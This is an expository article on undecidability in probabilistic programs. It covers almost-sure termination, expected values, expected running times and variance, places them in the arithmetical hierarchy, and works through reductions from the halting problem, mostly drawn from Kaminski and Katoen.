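# Exact and approximate questions about probabilistic programs: what is undecidable and what can be estimated

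## What is a probabilistic program, and what makes a question about it undecidable?

A probabilistic program is a computer program that can toss coins as it runs, and the result of each toss determines what it does next. The same input can therefore lead to different outputs, each with its own probability, whereas an ordinary program gives only one output for each input, if it stops at all. Programmers use probabilistic programs to write randomised algorithms, cryptographers to describe randomised encryption, and machine-learning researchers to write down statistical models.

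No algorithm can determine, for every probabilistic program, whether it stops with probability one or what its average output is. These questions are harder than the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether an ordinary program ever stops. Yet people routinely and successfully estimate a probabilistic program's average output by running it ten thousand times and averaging the results. Explaining how both facts can be true requires some exact definitions.

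### A small language

Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja (2018), in *On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs*, use a small language in which a program can assign a value to a variable, run commands in sequence, branch with "if", repeat with "while", and toss a coin. The coin toss is written {P} [p] {Q}, which means that the program runs P with probability p and otherwise runs Q. The number p is a fraction, so the coin can be biased. An ordinary program is one with no coin tosses.

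Here is a short program in that language:

```
r := 0;
c := 1;
while (c ≠ 0) {
    r := 1 − r;
    {c := 0} [1/2] {c := 1}
}
```

Each round of the loop switches r between 0 and 1 and then tosses a fair coin. The loop repeats until the coin lands heads, which sets c to 0. The output r is 1 if the number of tosses was odd and 0 if it was even. We call this the parity program.

A run is one execution of the program with the result of every coin toss fixed. The runs of the parity program are heads, tails–heads, tails–tails–heads and so on, plus a single endless run of tails. A run with n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of an odd number of tosses is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. A quicker way to find this probability, q, is to solve an equation for it. The total is odd if the first toss is heads (probability 1/2), or if it is tails and the number of remaining tosses is even, so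 q = 1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − q), which gives q = 2/3.

A program's output distribution lists its possible results with their probabilities. The parity program outputs 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. The termination probability is the total probability of the runs that end. Although the parity program can run forever, it does so with probability zero, so its termination probability is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Stopping with probability 1 on a given input is called almost-sure termination.

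The probabilities of a program's outputs can add up to less than one, because some runs may never end. For example, a program that outputs 1 on heads and loops forever on tails outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the missing 1/2 is the probability that it never stops. The expected value of a non-negative output is the sum, over all runs that end, of the run's probability times its output, so endless runs count as zero. This program therefore has expected value 1/2, even though the only value it can output is 1.

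The expected running time is the average number of steps a program takes. Kaminski and colleagues compute it by adding up the probabilities that the program runs for more than k steps, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If only tosses count as steps, the parity program's expected running time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

### Stopping with probability one after an infinite average wait

A program can stop with probability one and still have an infinite expected running time. The standard example is a random walk:

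```
x := 10;
while (x > 0) {
    {x := x − 1} [1/2] {x := x + 1}
}
```

Let p be the probability that the walk ever reaches the position one below its current one. It steps down at once with probability 1/2; otherwise it steps up and must then come down two positions. So p = 1/2 + 1/2 · p². The only solution is p = 1, so the walk reaches zero with probability 1.

Let t be the average number of moves needed to get one position lower. The first move always happens, and half the time it leaves two positions to descend, so t = 1 + 1/2 · 2t = 1 + t. No finite number satisfies this equation, so the average is infinite. Programs whose expected number of steps is finite have a stronger property, called positive almost-sure termination.

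A second example from Kaminski and colleagues shows how a program's expected running time can be infinite. Start with x = 1 and toss a fair coin until it lands heads, doubling x at every toss. Then count x down to zero, one unit at a time. With probability 1/2ⁿ the program makes n tosses, so x reaches 2ⁿ and the countdown takes 2ⁿ rounds. Each possible number of tosses adds 1/2ⁿ · 2ⁿ = 1 to the average, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite sum. The tossing alone takes a finite expected time, and the countdown finishes on every input, so two programs with finite expected running times can have an infinite one when run in sequence. Someone watching the runs would see little sign of this, because only about one run in a thousand takes more than ten tosses. Those runs need at least 2,048 rounds of countdown.

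### Decidable, semi-decidable, reducible

In computability theory, a "problem" is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this program stop on this input?" for every program and every input. The problem is decidable if one algorithm always stops and answers every question in the family correctly.

The halting problem is undecidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* traces this result to Alan Turing's work of 1937 and gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program H could decide halting. Let G be a program that takes the text of a program as input and uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. G loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When G is run on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it does not. This means H is wrong about G, so H cannot exist.

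Halting is still semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The algorithm runs the program and reports if it stops. The opposite problem, whether a program runs forever, is not semi-decidable. Emil Post observed in 1944 that a problem is decidable if both it and its opposite are semi-decidable, since one can alternate between the two searches until one succeeds.

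Most other undecidability proofs work by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a computable translation that turns every question of A into a question of B with the same answer. For example, the halting problem reduces to the problem "does this program ever output 0?" For any program Q and input x, one can write a new program that first runs Q on x and then outputs 0. The new program outputs 0 exactly when Q stops on x. An algorithm for the output problem would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. To prove B hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into B, not the other way around.

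### How undecidable?

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks the difficulty of undecidable problems by the logical form of their definitions. A program halts on an input if *there is* a number k such that it has stopped after k steps. We can check any given k by running the program for k steps, so the definition needs only one quantifier. Halting on all inputs takes two, because *for every* input *there is* such a k. Halting on all but finitely many inputs takes three, because *there is* some bound such that *for every* input beyond it *there is* such a k. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one, so the hierarchy counts only alternations between the two kinds. The letter Σ marks definitions that begin with "there is", and Π marks those that begin with "for every".

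| Level | Pattern | Problem about ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is | The program halts on a given input |
| Π1 | for all | The program runs forever on a given input |
| Σ2 | there is, for all | The program runs forever on at least one input |
| Π2 | for all, there is | The program halts on every input |
| Σ3 | there is, for all, there is | The program halts on all but finitely many inputs |
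| Π3 | for all, there is, for all | The program runs forever on infinitely many inputs |

The semi-decidable problems are exactly those in Σ1. Each problem in the table is also complete for its level, which means that it belongs to that level and every other problem there reduces to it. A problem complete for Σ2, for example, cannot also belong to Π2 or to any lower level. Katoen's lecture slides *Hardness of Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2018) use the same three halting problems and their opposites as reference points.

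An imaginary device that answers any halting question in a single step helps explain the second level. With this device, every Σ2 problem becomes semi-decidable, but halting on every input still does not. Kaminski and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a measure of "how unsolvable" a problem is, and it also covers questions about probabilistic programs. For example, deciding whether a probabilistic program terminates almost surely on one given input is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input.

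### Numbers that an algorithm can compute, and numbers it can only approach

Termination probabilities and expected values are numbers, and the counterpart of "decidable" for numbers is "computable". A real number is computable if an algorithm can approximate it to any desired accuracy. *Benign approximations and non-speedability* (Hölzl and Janicki, 2023) requires the algorithm to produce fractions x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that xₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of the number for every n. All fractions are computable, and so are √2 and π.

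A number is approximable from below ("left-computable" in Hölzl and Janicki's terminology) if an algorithm produces a rising sequence of fractions that converges to it. This is weaker than computability, because there may be no computable bound on how far each fraction is from the number. Every computable number is approximable from below, but the converse is false.

Every termination probability can be approximated from below. For each k, the coin flips in the first k steps have only finitely many possible outcomes, so an algorithm can follow them all and add up the probabilities of the runs that have ended. This sum never decreases as k grows and converges to the termination probability.

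However, some termination probabilities are not computable. We can number all ordinary programs that take no input 0, 1, 2 and so on. A probabilistic program can then toss a fair coin until it gets heads, count the tails, and run the ordinary program with that number. It picks program n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so its termination probability, h, is the sum of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ over all n for which program n halts. An algorithm that computed h would solve the halting problem. To find out whether program n halts, we could run all the programs side by side until those that have halted account for all of h except an amount smaller than 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If program n is still running then, it will never halt, because adding its 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ would bring the total above h.

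*Computability and Physical Theories* (2018) constructs a similar number and describes how estimates of it can behave. A program near the start of the list may take an enormous number of steps to halt, and when it does, an estimate that had long looked settled jumps by about a third. No algorithm can produce a falling sequence that converges to this number, because the falling and rising sequences together would make it computable. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, make the same point about expected values. If an algorithm could list all the upper bounds as well as all the lower ones, the value would be computable, but in general no algorithm can.

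Each program in a family can have a computable termination probability even if no single algorithm can compute that probability for every program in the family. For example, an ordinary program terminates on a given input with probability 0 or 1, and both numbers are computable. The halting problem is to determine which of the two is correct for every program and input, and no algorithm can do this.

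### Rice's theorem

Halting is one of many undecidable questions about programs. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Henry Gordon Rice (1953) studied programs that list sets of whole numbers. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can tell from a program whether the set it lists has the property. The usual modern version replaces the sets with the functions that programs compute. It applies to any non-trivial property that depends only on what a program computes, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and some do not.

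The theorem carries over to probabilistic programs, with output distributions in place of functions. It applies to any property that depends only on the output distribution and that some probabilistic programs have and others lack, such as "outputs 1 with probability 2/3" or "stops with probability one". For the proof, we can assume that a program that loops forever, and so outputs nothing, lacks the property. If it has the property, we argue about the opposite property instead. Some program A has the property. For any ordinary program Q and input x, we can write a program R that first runs Q on x, throws the result away, and then behaves like A.

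If Q halts on x, R has the same output distribution as A, so it has the property. If Q never halts on x, R never outputs anything and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide whether Q halts on x, which no algorithm can do for every Q and x.

The theorem covers what programs output, not their text or inner workings. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which can be decided by running the program and counting its steps. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover expected running time, because that isn't a feature of the output distribution. But the construction in the proof shows that whether the expected running time is finite is undecidable, since with the parity program as A, the program R has a finite expected running time exactly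 when Q halts.

Rice's theorem shows that no single algorithm can judge every program. An algorithm may still be able to judge a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses, so it is a mistake to read the theorem as ruling out all verification. For example, the two-line calculation for the parity program proved a fact about its output distribution. Rice made the same point in 1953 when he wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

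Restricting the language can also make questions decidable. Without the while loop, a program has only finitely many runs on each input, and an algorithm can list them all and add up their probabilities. But Rice showed that his result still holds for programs that always return a value, and even for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts. The set of values such a program returns over all its inputs can still be infinite, and questions about the whole set remain undecidable.

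Rice's theorem allows a checker that always stops and is never wrong, provided it sometimes answers "don't know". It must give that answer on infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, their correct answers could be stored in a lookup table, and the checker and table together would decide the property. A checker that always answers "don't know" also meets this standard, so a checker's usefulness in practice depends on how many programs of interest it can settle.

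### Four meanings of "probabilistic"

The word "probabilistic" can refer to four different things in this subject, and a guarantee about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

The program itself may toss coins, as the parity program does. The probability is then over these tosses, with the program and its input fixed. The question "does it output 1 with probability 2/3?" has the same answer however the coins land.

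The randomness can also come from the inputs to an ordinary program. For example, a program might read a positive whole number and output 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. If the input is n with probability 1/2ⁿ, the output is 1 with probability 2/3, as it is for the parity program. Mathematically, the coin tosses have only moved outside the program, but the practical difference is large because someone has to know or assume what distribution the inputs come from.

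The checker may use randomness. An algorithm that runs the parity program a thousand times and reports the share of ones will report a slightly different number each time it is used. Its report will still be within 0.05 of the true probability with at least 98 percent probability. The 98 percent refers to the randomness of the sampling, and the guarantee holds for every program that always stops and outputs 0 or 1.

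A checker may also use no randomness and be wrong about some programs. It might give the right answer for 99 percent of programs, though that figure is meaningful only once we specify how programs are drawn or counted. Rerunning a coin-tossing checker gives it another chance to be right, but a checker that uses no randomness will repeat the same wrong answer every time.

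## How hard is it to find a program's expected value exactly?

The parity program has an expected value of 2/3, and a two-line calculation proves it. No algorithm can find such a proof for every program. To measure how hard the task is, Kaminski and Katoen split it into three yes-or-no questions, each about a program, an input, the program's expected value E on that input, and a fraction q.

| Question | Level | Equally hard question about an ordinary program |
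|---|---|---|
| Is E greater than q? | Σ1-complete | Does it halt on a given input? |
| Is E less than q? | Σ2-complete | Does it run forever on at least one input? |
| Is E equal to q? | Π2-complete | Does it halt on every input? |

All three questions are undecidable, but an algorithm can confirm that E is greater than q whenever this is true. No algorithm can do the same for "less than" or "equal to". Each proof uses a formula to show that the question is no harder than its level and a reduction to show that it is no easier.

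### Formulas from a sum that only grows

Let Sₙ be the part of the expected value E that comes from runs ending within n steps. An algorithm can compute Sₙ exactly. The method is the same as for approximating a termination probability from below, except that the algorithm also multiplies each finished run's probability by its output. Outputs are never negative, so the sums Sₙ never decrease as n grows, and their limit is E.

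If only tosses count as steps, the sums for the parity program are S₁ = 1/2, S₃ = 5/8 and S₅ = 21/32, and they approach 2/3.

The formula for "greater than" needs one quantifier:

E > q exactly when there is an n such that Sₙ > q.

If E is greater than q, some sum must exceed q, because the sums come arbitrarily close to E. After that, no sum can fall back below q. An algorithm can therefore compute S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, and stop when one exceeds q. For the parity program and q = 0.65, it stops at S₅, which is about 0.656.

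For "less than", it is tempting to write "for every n, Sₙ < q". But every sum of the parity program is less than 2/3, and its expected value is still exactly 2/3. The formula has to keep the sums a fixed distance away from q:

E < q exactly when there is a δ > 0 such that for every n, Sₙ < q − δ.

For example, when q = 0.7, the parity program satisfies this with δ = 0.03. The condition needs "for every" because an unfinished run may still add to the sum, no matter how many steps the algorithm has followed. The condition therefore has the form "there is, for all", which is Σ2.

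E equals q when it is neither greater nor less than q. Negating both formulas gives two conditions:

E = q exactly when Sₙ ≤ q for every n and, for every δ > 0, there is an n such that Sₙ ≥ q − δ.

In words, the sums never exceed q but get as close to it as we like. Moving the quantifiers to the front gives two "for every" quantifiers followed by one "there is". The two "for every" quantifiers can be merged into one, so the formula is Π2.

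With the imaginary device that answers halting questions, E < q is semi-decidable, but E = q is still not. To confirm that E < q, we try δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each δ, we write an ordinary program that computes S₀, S₁, S₂, … and halts if a sum reaches q − δ, then ask the device whether it halts. One "no" proves that E < q. To confirm that E = q, we would need a "yes" for every δ, which means infinitely many answers.

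### A coin toss that contains the halting problem

To show that "greater than" is as hard as halting, Kaminski and Katoen take any ordinary program Q and input x and build this program:

```
v := 0;
{v := 1} [1/2] {run Q on x; v := 1}
```

If the coin lands heads, the program outputs 1 immediately. If it lands tails, the program runs Q on x and outputs 1 only if Q halts. If Q halts on x, the output is 1 either way, so E = 1. If Q runs forever on x, the tails branch never ends and contributes nothing to E, so E = 1/2. Therefore E is greater than 1/2 exactly when Q halts on x. The halting problem is Σ1-complete, so every problem in Σ1 reduces to deciding whether E is greater than q.

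Kaminski (2019), in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*, uses a program with no output that does nothing on heads and runs Q on tails. It terminates with probability 1 if Q terminates and 1/2 if Q doesn't, so the result also holds for termination probabilities.

The two possible expected values are far enough apart that an algorithm that always computed E to within 1/5 would distinguish them and so solve the halting problem. The undecidability comes from the tails branch, where a run that has not ended yet may or may not end later, and not from demanding an exact answer.

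### A lottery that always ends

The problem can be hard even without endless runs. For "less than" and "equal to", Kaminski and Katoen use a program that stops with probability one whatever Q does. Q is again an ordinary program, and we number its possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on.

```
i := 0;
more := 1;
while (more = 1) { {more := 0} [1/2] {i := i + 1} };
k := 0;
more := 1;
while (more = 1) { {more := 0} [1/2] {k := k + 1} };
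v := 0;
run Q on input number i for at most k steps;
if (Q halted after exactly k steps) { v := 2^(k+1) }
```

The program draws an input i and a number of steps k at random. It returns 2ᵏ⁺¹ if Q halts on input i after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise.

The first loop counts the tails before the first heads, so it produces i with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. This is called a geometric distribution. The second loop draws k in the same way and independently of i. The probability of drawing a particular pair is therefore

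1/2ⁱ⁺¹ · 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ = 1/2ⁱ⁺ᵏ⁺².

(The 2015 preprint misprints the first factor as 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, though its product is correct.)

Suppose Q halts on input i after k steps. Only this value of k wins a prize for input i. The program draws it with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ and pays 2ᵏ⁺¹, and these two numbers cancel. Input i therefore adds exactly 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ to the expected value, however long Q takes to halt on it. If Q never halts on input i, that input adds nothing. So

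E = the sum of 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ over all inputs i on which Q halts.

The terms 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … over all inputs add up to 1, so E = 1 if Q halts on every input. If Q runs forever on some input, that input's term is missing from the sum and E < 1.

Deciding whether E is less than 1 therefore means deciding whether Q runs forever on at least one input, which is Σ2-complete. Deciding whether E equals 1 means deciding whether Q halts on every input, which is Π2-complete.

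For example, suppose Q halts on every input except input 3. The table shows the first five inputs, with halting times chosen for illustration.

| Input i | Q halts after | Prize | Probability of winning it | Contribution to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 steps | 8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5 steps | 64 | 1/256 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 step | 4 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 3 | never | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 steps | 2,097,152 | 1/67,108,864 | 1/32 |

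Only the 1/16 for input 3 is missing, so E = 15/16.

If Q instead halts on input 3 after a billion steps, the expected value rises to 1. The two lotteries differ only if the program draws i = 3 and k = 1,000,000,000, which has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁵, so sampling would not reveal the difference. The sums Sₙ are the same for both lotteries until n reaches at least a billion. An algorithm that computes these sums will get values that settle just below 15/16, and it cannot determine whether the remaining 1/16 will be added later.

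### Why the lottery is hard even though it ends

The lottery can run forever only if one of its two loops tosses tails forever, which has probability zero. The simulation of Q stops after at most k steps. Even the expected running time is finite, at least if we number the inputs in a standard way, because the probability of drawing large values of i and k shrinks much faster than the time needed to set up input i and simulate k steps grows.

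A simpler lottery draws only i, runs Q on input i until it halts, and then pays 1. It has the same expected value as the original, but it may run forever. The original's step limit makes those endless runs stop and pay nothing, and its larger prizes make up for the times when the limit stops Q before it would have halted.

The problem is still hard because the program's output has no known upper limit. Suppose instead that a program stops with probability one and we know its output never exceeds B. Let Sₙ be the contribution to the expected value E from runs that finish within n steps, and let rₙ be the probability that the program is still running after n steps. The unfinished runs can add at most B · rₙ, so E lies between Sₙ and Sₙ + B · rₙ. As n grows, rₙ goes to zero and both bounds converge to E, so an algorithm can compute E to any desired accuracy.

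This method fails for the lottery because its largest prize depends on how long Q takes to halt, and no algorithm can compute an upper bound on that time for every Q. After a million steps, the unfinished runs have a tiny total probability, but they may still add 1/16 to the expected value.

The lottery can even have an expected value that no algorithm can compute. Let Q take a number i and run the i-th ordinary program from the numbered list in the previous section. Then E is the sum of 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ over all i for which program i halts. This sum is h, the non-computable termination probability from that section, but here it is the expected value of a single program that stops with probability one.

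Kaminski and Katoen (2018), in *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost–Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard*, point out that the lottery makes all its coin tosses before doing any other computing. They take this as possible evidence that every probabilistic program can be rewritten this way. The lottery is then an ordinary computation applied to two random numbers, and the hard part is adding up its results over infinitely many pairs.

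They also suggest looking for types of programs for which an algorithm can decide, for any given δ, whether the sums stay below q − δ forever. An algorithm could then list upper bounds too, so the expected values of such programs would be computable.

### "Less than" and "at most"

Kaminski was surprised that upper bounds were harder than lower bounds. Upper bounds tend to be easier when people prove facts about loops by hand, and the thesis does not explain the mismatch.

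The upper-bound question is easier if we replace "less than" with "at most". E is at most q exactly when Sₙ ≤ q for every n. This condition has a single universal quantifier, so the question is in Π1. An algorithm can refute the claim when it is false by finding a sum greater than q, but it cannot always confirm the claim when it is true. "E is at least q" is the negation of "E is less than q", so it is Π2-complete. With "at most" and "at least", upper bounds are therefore easier than lower bounds.

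The same reasoning applies to bounds that must hold on every input. Let g be a computable function that assigns a fraction to each input. Kaminski conjectures, without investigating further, that "E is at least g on every input" is Π2-complete and "E is at most g on every input" is Π3-complete. The second conjecture cannot be right. E is at most g on every input exactly when, for every input and every n, the sum Sₙ on that input is at most g. Both quantifiers are "for every", so they can be combined into one, and the question is in Π1. The question has the Π3 form only if E must be strictly less than g on every input, because each input then needs its own δ.

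This fits experience with proofs by hand. Proving that E is at most q requires showing only that the sums never exceed q, while proving that E is at least q requires showing that they come as close to q as we like.

### Is the expected value finite?

An expected value can be infinite even if every output is finite. E is finite exactly when there is a fraction q such that Sₙ ≤ q for every n, which is a Σ2 formula. Katoen lists deciding whether E is finite as Σ2-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether a particular number is a strict upper bound on E.

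A program in *Inferring Covariances for Probabilistic Programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2016) shows why. It starts with v = 0 and input 0, and in each round it simulates one more step of Q on the current input. If that step makes Q halt, the program sets v to 2ˣ, where x is the round number, and moves on to the next input. At the end of each round, the program tosses a fair coin. It stops and outputs v if the coin lands heads, and otherwise starts another round.

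The program stops right after round x with probability 1/2ˣ. If it has just set v to 2ˣ, stopping there adds 1/2ˣ · 2ˣ = 1 to the expected value. If Q halts on every input, this happens in infinitely many rounds, so E is infinite. If Q runs forever on some input, the program never gets past that input, so v stops growing and E is finite. An algorithm that decides whether E is finite would therefore also decide whether Q halts on every input.

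### Variance and covariance

The variance of an output v measures how widely v spreads around its expected value E(v), and it helps determine how many samples an accurate estimate needs. It equals E(v²) − E(v)². The covariance of two outputs v and w equals E(vw) − E(v) · E(w), and it is positive if the two tend to be large together. The variance of v is the covariance of v with itself.

Kaminski and colleagues proved that deciding whether a covariance or variance is greater than q is Σ2-complete, and so is deciding whether it is less than q. An algorithm can list the lower bounds on an expected value, but no algorithm can list the lower or the upper bounds on a covariance.

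The reason is that the covariance is a difference, A − B, where A = E(vw) and B = E(v) · E(w). An algorithm can approximate both A and B from below, using sums Aₙ and Bₙ that never decrease. But Aₙ − Bₙ rises when Aₙ grows and falls when Bₙ grows.

A program that always outputs 1 and stops with probability one has variance 0. If the runs that have ended so far have total probability t, the estimates of E(v) and E(v²) are both t, so the estimated variance is t − t². This estimate rises from 0 to 1/4 as t grows from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as t grows to 1. The estimates converge to the right answer, but none of them is guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound.

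To be sure that A − B is greater than q, we need a lower bound on A and an upper bound on B:

A − B > q exactly when there exist δ > 0 and m such that, for every n, Aₘ − Bₙ > q + δ.

To be sure that A − B is less than q, we need an upper bound on A and a lower bound on B:

A − B < q exactly when there exist δ > 0 and m such that, for every n, Aₙ − Bₘ < q − δ.

Either way, one of the two quantities needs an upper bound, and this brings in the "for every". (The 2016 paper leaves δ out of the first formula. Without it, the formula can also hold when A − B equals q.)

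The same problem arises for expected values if outputs can be negative, because the expected value is then a sum of gains minus a sum of losses. If the player had to pay the lottery's prizes instead of receiving them, the expected value would be −E. This is greater than −1 exactly when E is less than 1, and deciding whether E is less than 1 is Σ2-complete. So an algorithm can list lower bounds on expected values only because outputs are never negative.

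To prove that both bounds on the variance are hard, Kaminski and colleagues take any probabilistic program C and build a new program that tosses a fair coin, stops at once on heads and runs C on tails. The output v is 1 if the new program stops, and endless runs count as 0. If C terminates with probability p, the new program stops with probability t = (1 + p)/2. Since v is always 0 or 1, v² = v, and the variance is t − t² = t(1 − t). As t is at least 1/2, the variance is 0 only if t = 1, which means p = 1. The variance is therefore greater than 0 exactly when C does not terminate almost surely, which is Σ2-complete to decide.

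For the other bound, they make the program loop forever on heads, so t = p/2, which is at most 1/2. In this range t(1 − t) rises with t and reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at t = 1/2, so the variance is less than 1/4 exactly when p < 1. If p = 7/8, for example, the variance is 15/256 for the program that stops on heads and 63/256, just under 1/4, for the program that loops on heads.

Deciding whether a covariance is exactly q is harder than deciding either bound. In *On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs*, Kaminski and colleagues show that the question is in Δ3, the class of problems in both Σ3 and Π3, and that it is hard for both Σ2 and Π2.

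Deciding whether the covariance of v and w equals q is in Δ3 because it combines a Σ2 condition with a Π2 condition, and any such combination is in Δ3. The Σ2 condition is that the covariance exists, which requires E(v), E(w) and E(vw) to be finite. The Π2 condition is that the covariance is neither greater nor less than q.

Each condition can make the question hard. The program that stops on heads always has a finite variance, which equals 0 exactly when C terminates almost surely, so the question is hard for Π2. It is also hard for Σ2. If the program that works in rounds is given a second output w that is always 1, the covariance of v and w is E(v) − E(v) · 1. This equals 0 exactly when E(v) is finite, because an infinite E(v) gives infinity minus infinity, which has no value.

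A problem that is hard for both Σ2 and Π2 belongs to neither class. It also cannot be complete for Δ3, because Δ3 has no complete problems. Kaminski cites this theorem from a 1967 book by the logician Hartley Rogers.

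## How hard is it to decide whether a program stops with probability one?

Deciding whether a probabilistic program stops with probability one is harder than the halting problem, even for a single input. One reason is that the exact probabilities matter, whereas whether an ordinary program halts depends only on which step follows which. The random walk from the first section moves up or down with probability 1/2 each and reaches zero with probability 1. Suppose we keep the same moves but make the probability 1/3 for down and 2/3 for up. The probability p of ever getting one position lower then satisfies p = 1/3 + 2/3 · p². The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct because the approximations from below start at 0 and never exceed 1/2. Starting from 10, the new walk reaches zero with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

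According to Kaminski and Katoen, most researchers assumed that almost-sure termination was harder than ordinary termination, but few had studied how much harder. The table shows the level for which each of several versions of the question is complete. In the last column, an adversary makes some of the program's choices and tries to keep it running. The class Π¹₁ lies above the whole arithmetical hierarchy.

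| Question | One input | Every input | One input, with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an ordinary program halt? | Σ1 | Π2 | Σ1 |
| Does a probabilistic program stop with probability one? | Π2 | Π2 | Π2 |
| Is its expected running time finite? | Σ2 | Π3 | Π¹₁ |
| Does one finite bound on the expected running time hold for all the adversary's strategies? | as above | as above | Σ2 |

### Drawing an input at random

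Let Tₙ be the probability that the program stops within n steps, the computable approximation from below described in the first section. The program stops with probability one exactly when, for every δ > 0, there is an n such that Tₙ ≥ 1 − δ. This condition has the form "for all, there is", so the question is in Π2.

To show that the question is no easier than that, Kaminski and Katoen take any ordinary program Q, number its inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and build this program:

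```
i := 0;
more := 1;
while (more = 1) { {more := 0} [1/2] {i := i + 1} };
run Q on input number i
```

This program is the simpler lottery from the previous section without its prize of 1. Its termination probability equals that lottery's expected value, the sum of 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ over all inputs i on which Q halts. The sum is 1 exactly when Q halts on every input, so an algorithm that decided almost-sure termination would also decide whether Q halts on every input, a Π2-complete problem.

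For example, let Q start from the number i + 1, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this process reaches 1 from every positive whole number. The program above stops with probability one exactly when the conjecture is true.

The probability of never stopping can be very small. If Q runs forever only on input 40, the termination probability is 1 − 1/2⁴¹, so about one run in 2.2 trillion never ends.

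The question becomes easier if such small differences cannot occur. Suppose we know that a program stops either with probability 1 or with probability at most 1/2. An algorithm can then confirm the first case by following all the runs until the finished ones have a total probability above 1/2, so the question is semi-decidable. It is still undecidable, because the program from the previous section that runs Q only on tails stops with probability 1 or 1/2, depending on whether Q halts.

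### Why asking about every input adds nothing

For ordinary programs, halting on every input is harder to decide than halting on one, because its definition has "for every input" in front of a "there is". The definition of almost-sure termination on one input already begins with "for every δ", so when "for every input" is added in front, the two universal quantifiers merge into one. Almost-sure termination on every input is therefore still in Π2.

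A direct translation also shows this. Given a probabilistic program P, we can write a new program that draws an input at random, as above, and runs P on it. If P stops with probability pᵢ on input i, the new program stops with probability p₀/2 + p₁/4 + p₂/8 + …, which equals 1 exactly when every pᵢ is 1. So deciding whether the new program, which takes no input, stops with probability one also decides whether P does so on every input.

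An ordinary program cannot do this. It could try the inputs one after another, but it would never finish, even if P halted on all of them. A random draw gives each input some probability, and each run has to handle only the input it drew.

The translation in the other direction is simpler. Given P and a particular input, we add a few lines at the start of P that replace whatever input it receives with the chosen one. The new program stops with probability one on every input exactly when P stops with probability one on the chosen input.

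### Is the expected running time finite?

Let Rₙ be the sum that defines the expected running time, cut off after n steps. The expected running time is finite exactly when there is a number c such that Rₙ ≤ c for every n. An algorithm can compute Rₙ, so this is a Σ2 condition.

Fixing c in advance leaves only "for every n", so whether the expected running time is at most, for example, a million steps is a Π1 question, and an algorithm can refute the claim whenever it is false. The extra difficulty comes from having to find a bound.

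To prove that the question is Σ2-complete, Kaminski and Katoen again start from an ordinary program Q. Their construction resembles the one that showed how hard it is to decide whether an expected value is finite, but it spends time instead of producing a large output:

```
x := 0;
i := 0;
more := 1;
start simulating Q on input 0;
while (more = 1) {
    simulate one more step of Q;
    if (Q has just halted) {
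        take 2^x idle steps;
        i := i + 1;
        start simulating Q on input i
    };
    x := x + 1;
    {more := 0} [1/2] {more := 1}
}
```

The variable x counts the coin tosses so far. Each toss stops the program with probability 1/2, so the program reaches round x with probability 1/2ˣ. If Q halts in that round, the program takes 2ˣ idle steps, which Kaminski and Katoen call "cheering". These steps add 1/2ˣ · 2ˣ = 1 to the expected running time, whatever the value of x.

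For example, suppose that Q halts on input 0 after two steps, on input 1 after three steps and on input 2 after one step, but runs forever on input 3. Rounds are numbered from zero, so the program finishes these three simulations in rounds 1, 4 and 5.

| Q halts on | Round x | Probability of reaching it | Idle steps | Added to the expected running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
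| Input 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 |
| Input 3 | never | – | none | 0 |

From round 6 onwards the program simulates Q on input 3, so it takes no further idle steps. If the rest of each round takes at most ten steps, those steps add at most 10 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 20 to the expected running time, which is therefore at most 23 steps.

Suppose instead that Q halts on input 3, but only after a billion steps. The program gets that far with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁵ and then takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁵ idle steps, which adds one more step to its expected running time. If Q halts on every input, each of the infinitely many inputs adds one step, so the expected running time is infinite. If Q runs forever on some input, the program never gets past the first such input, and its expected running time is finite.

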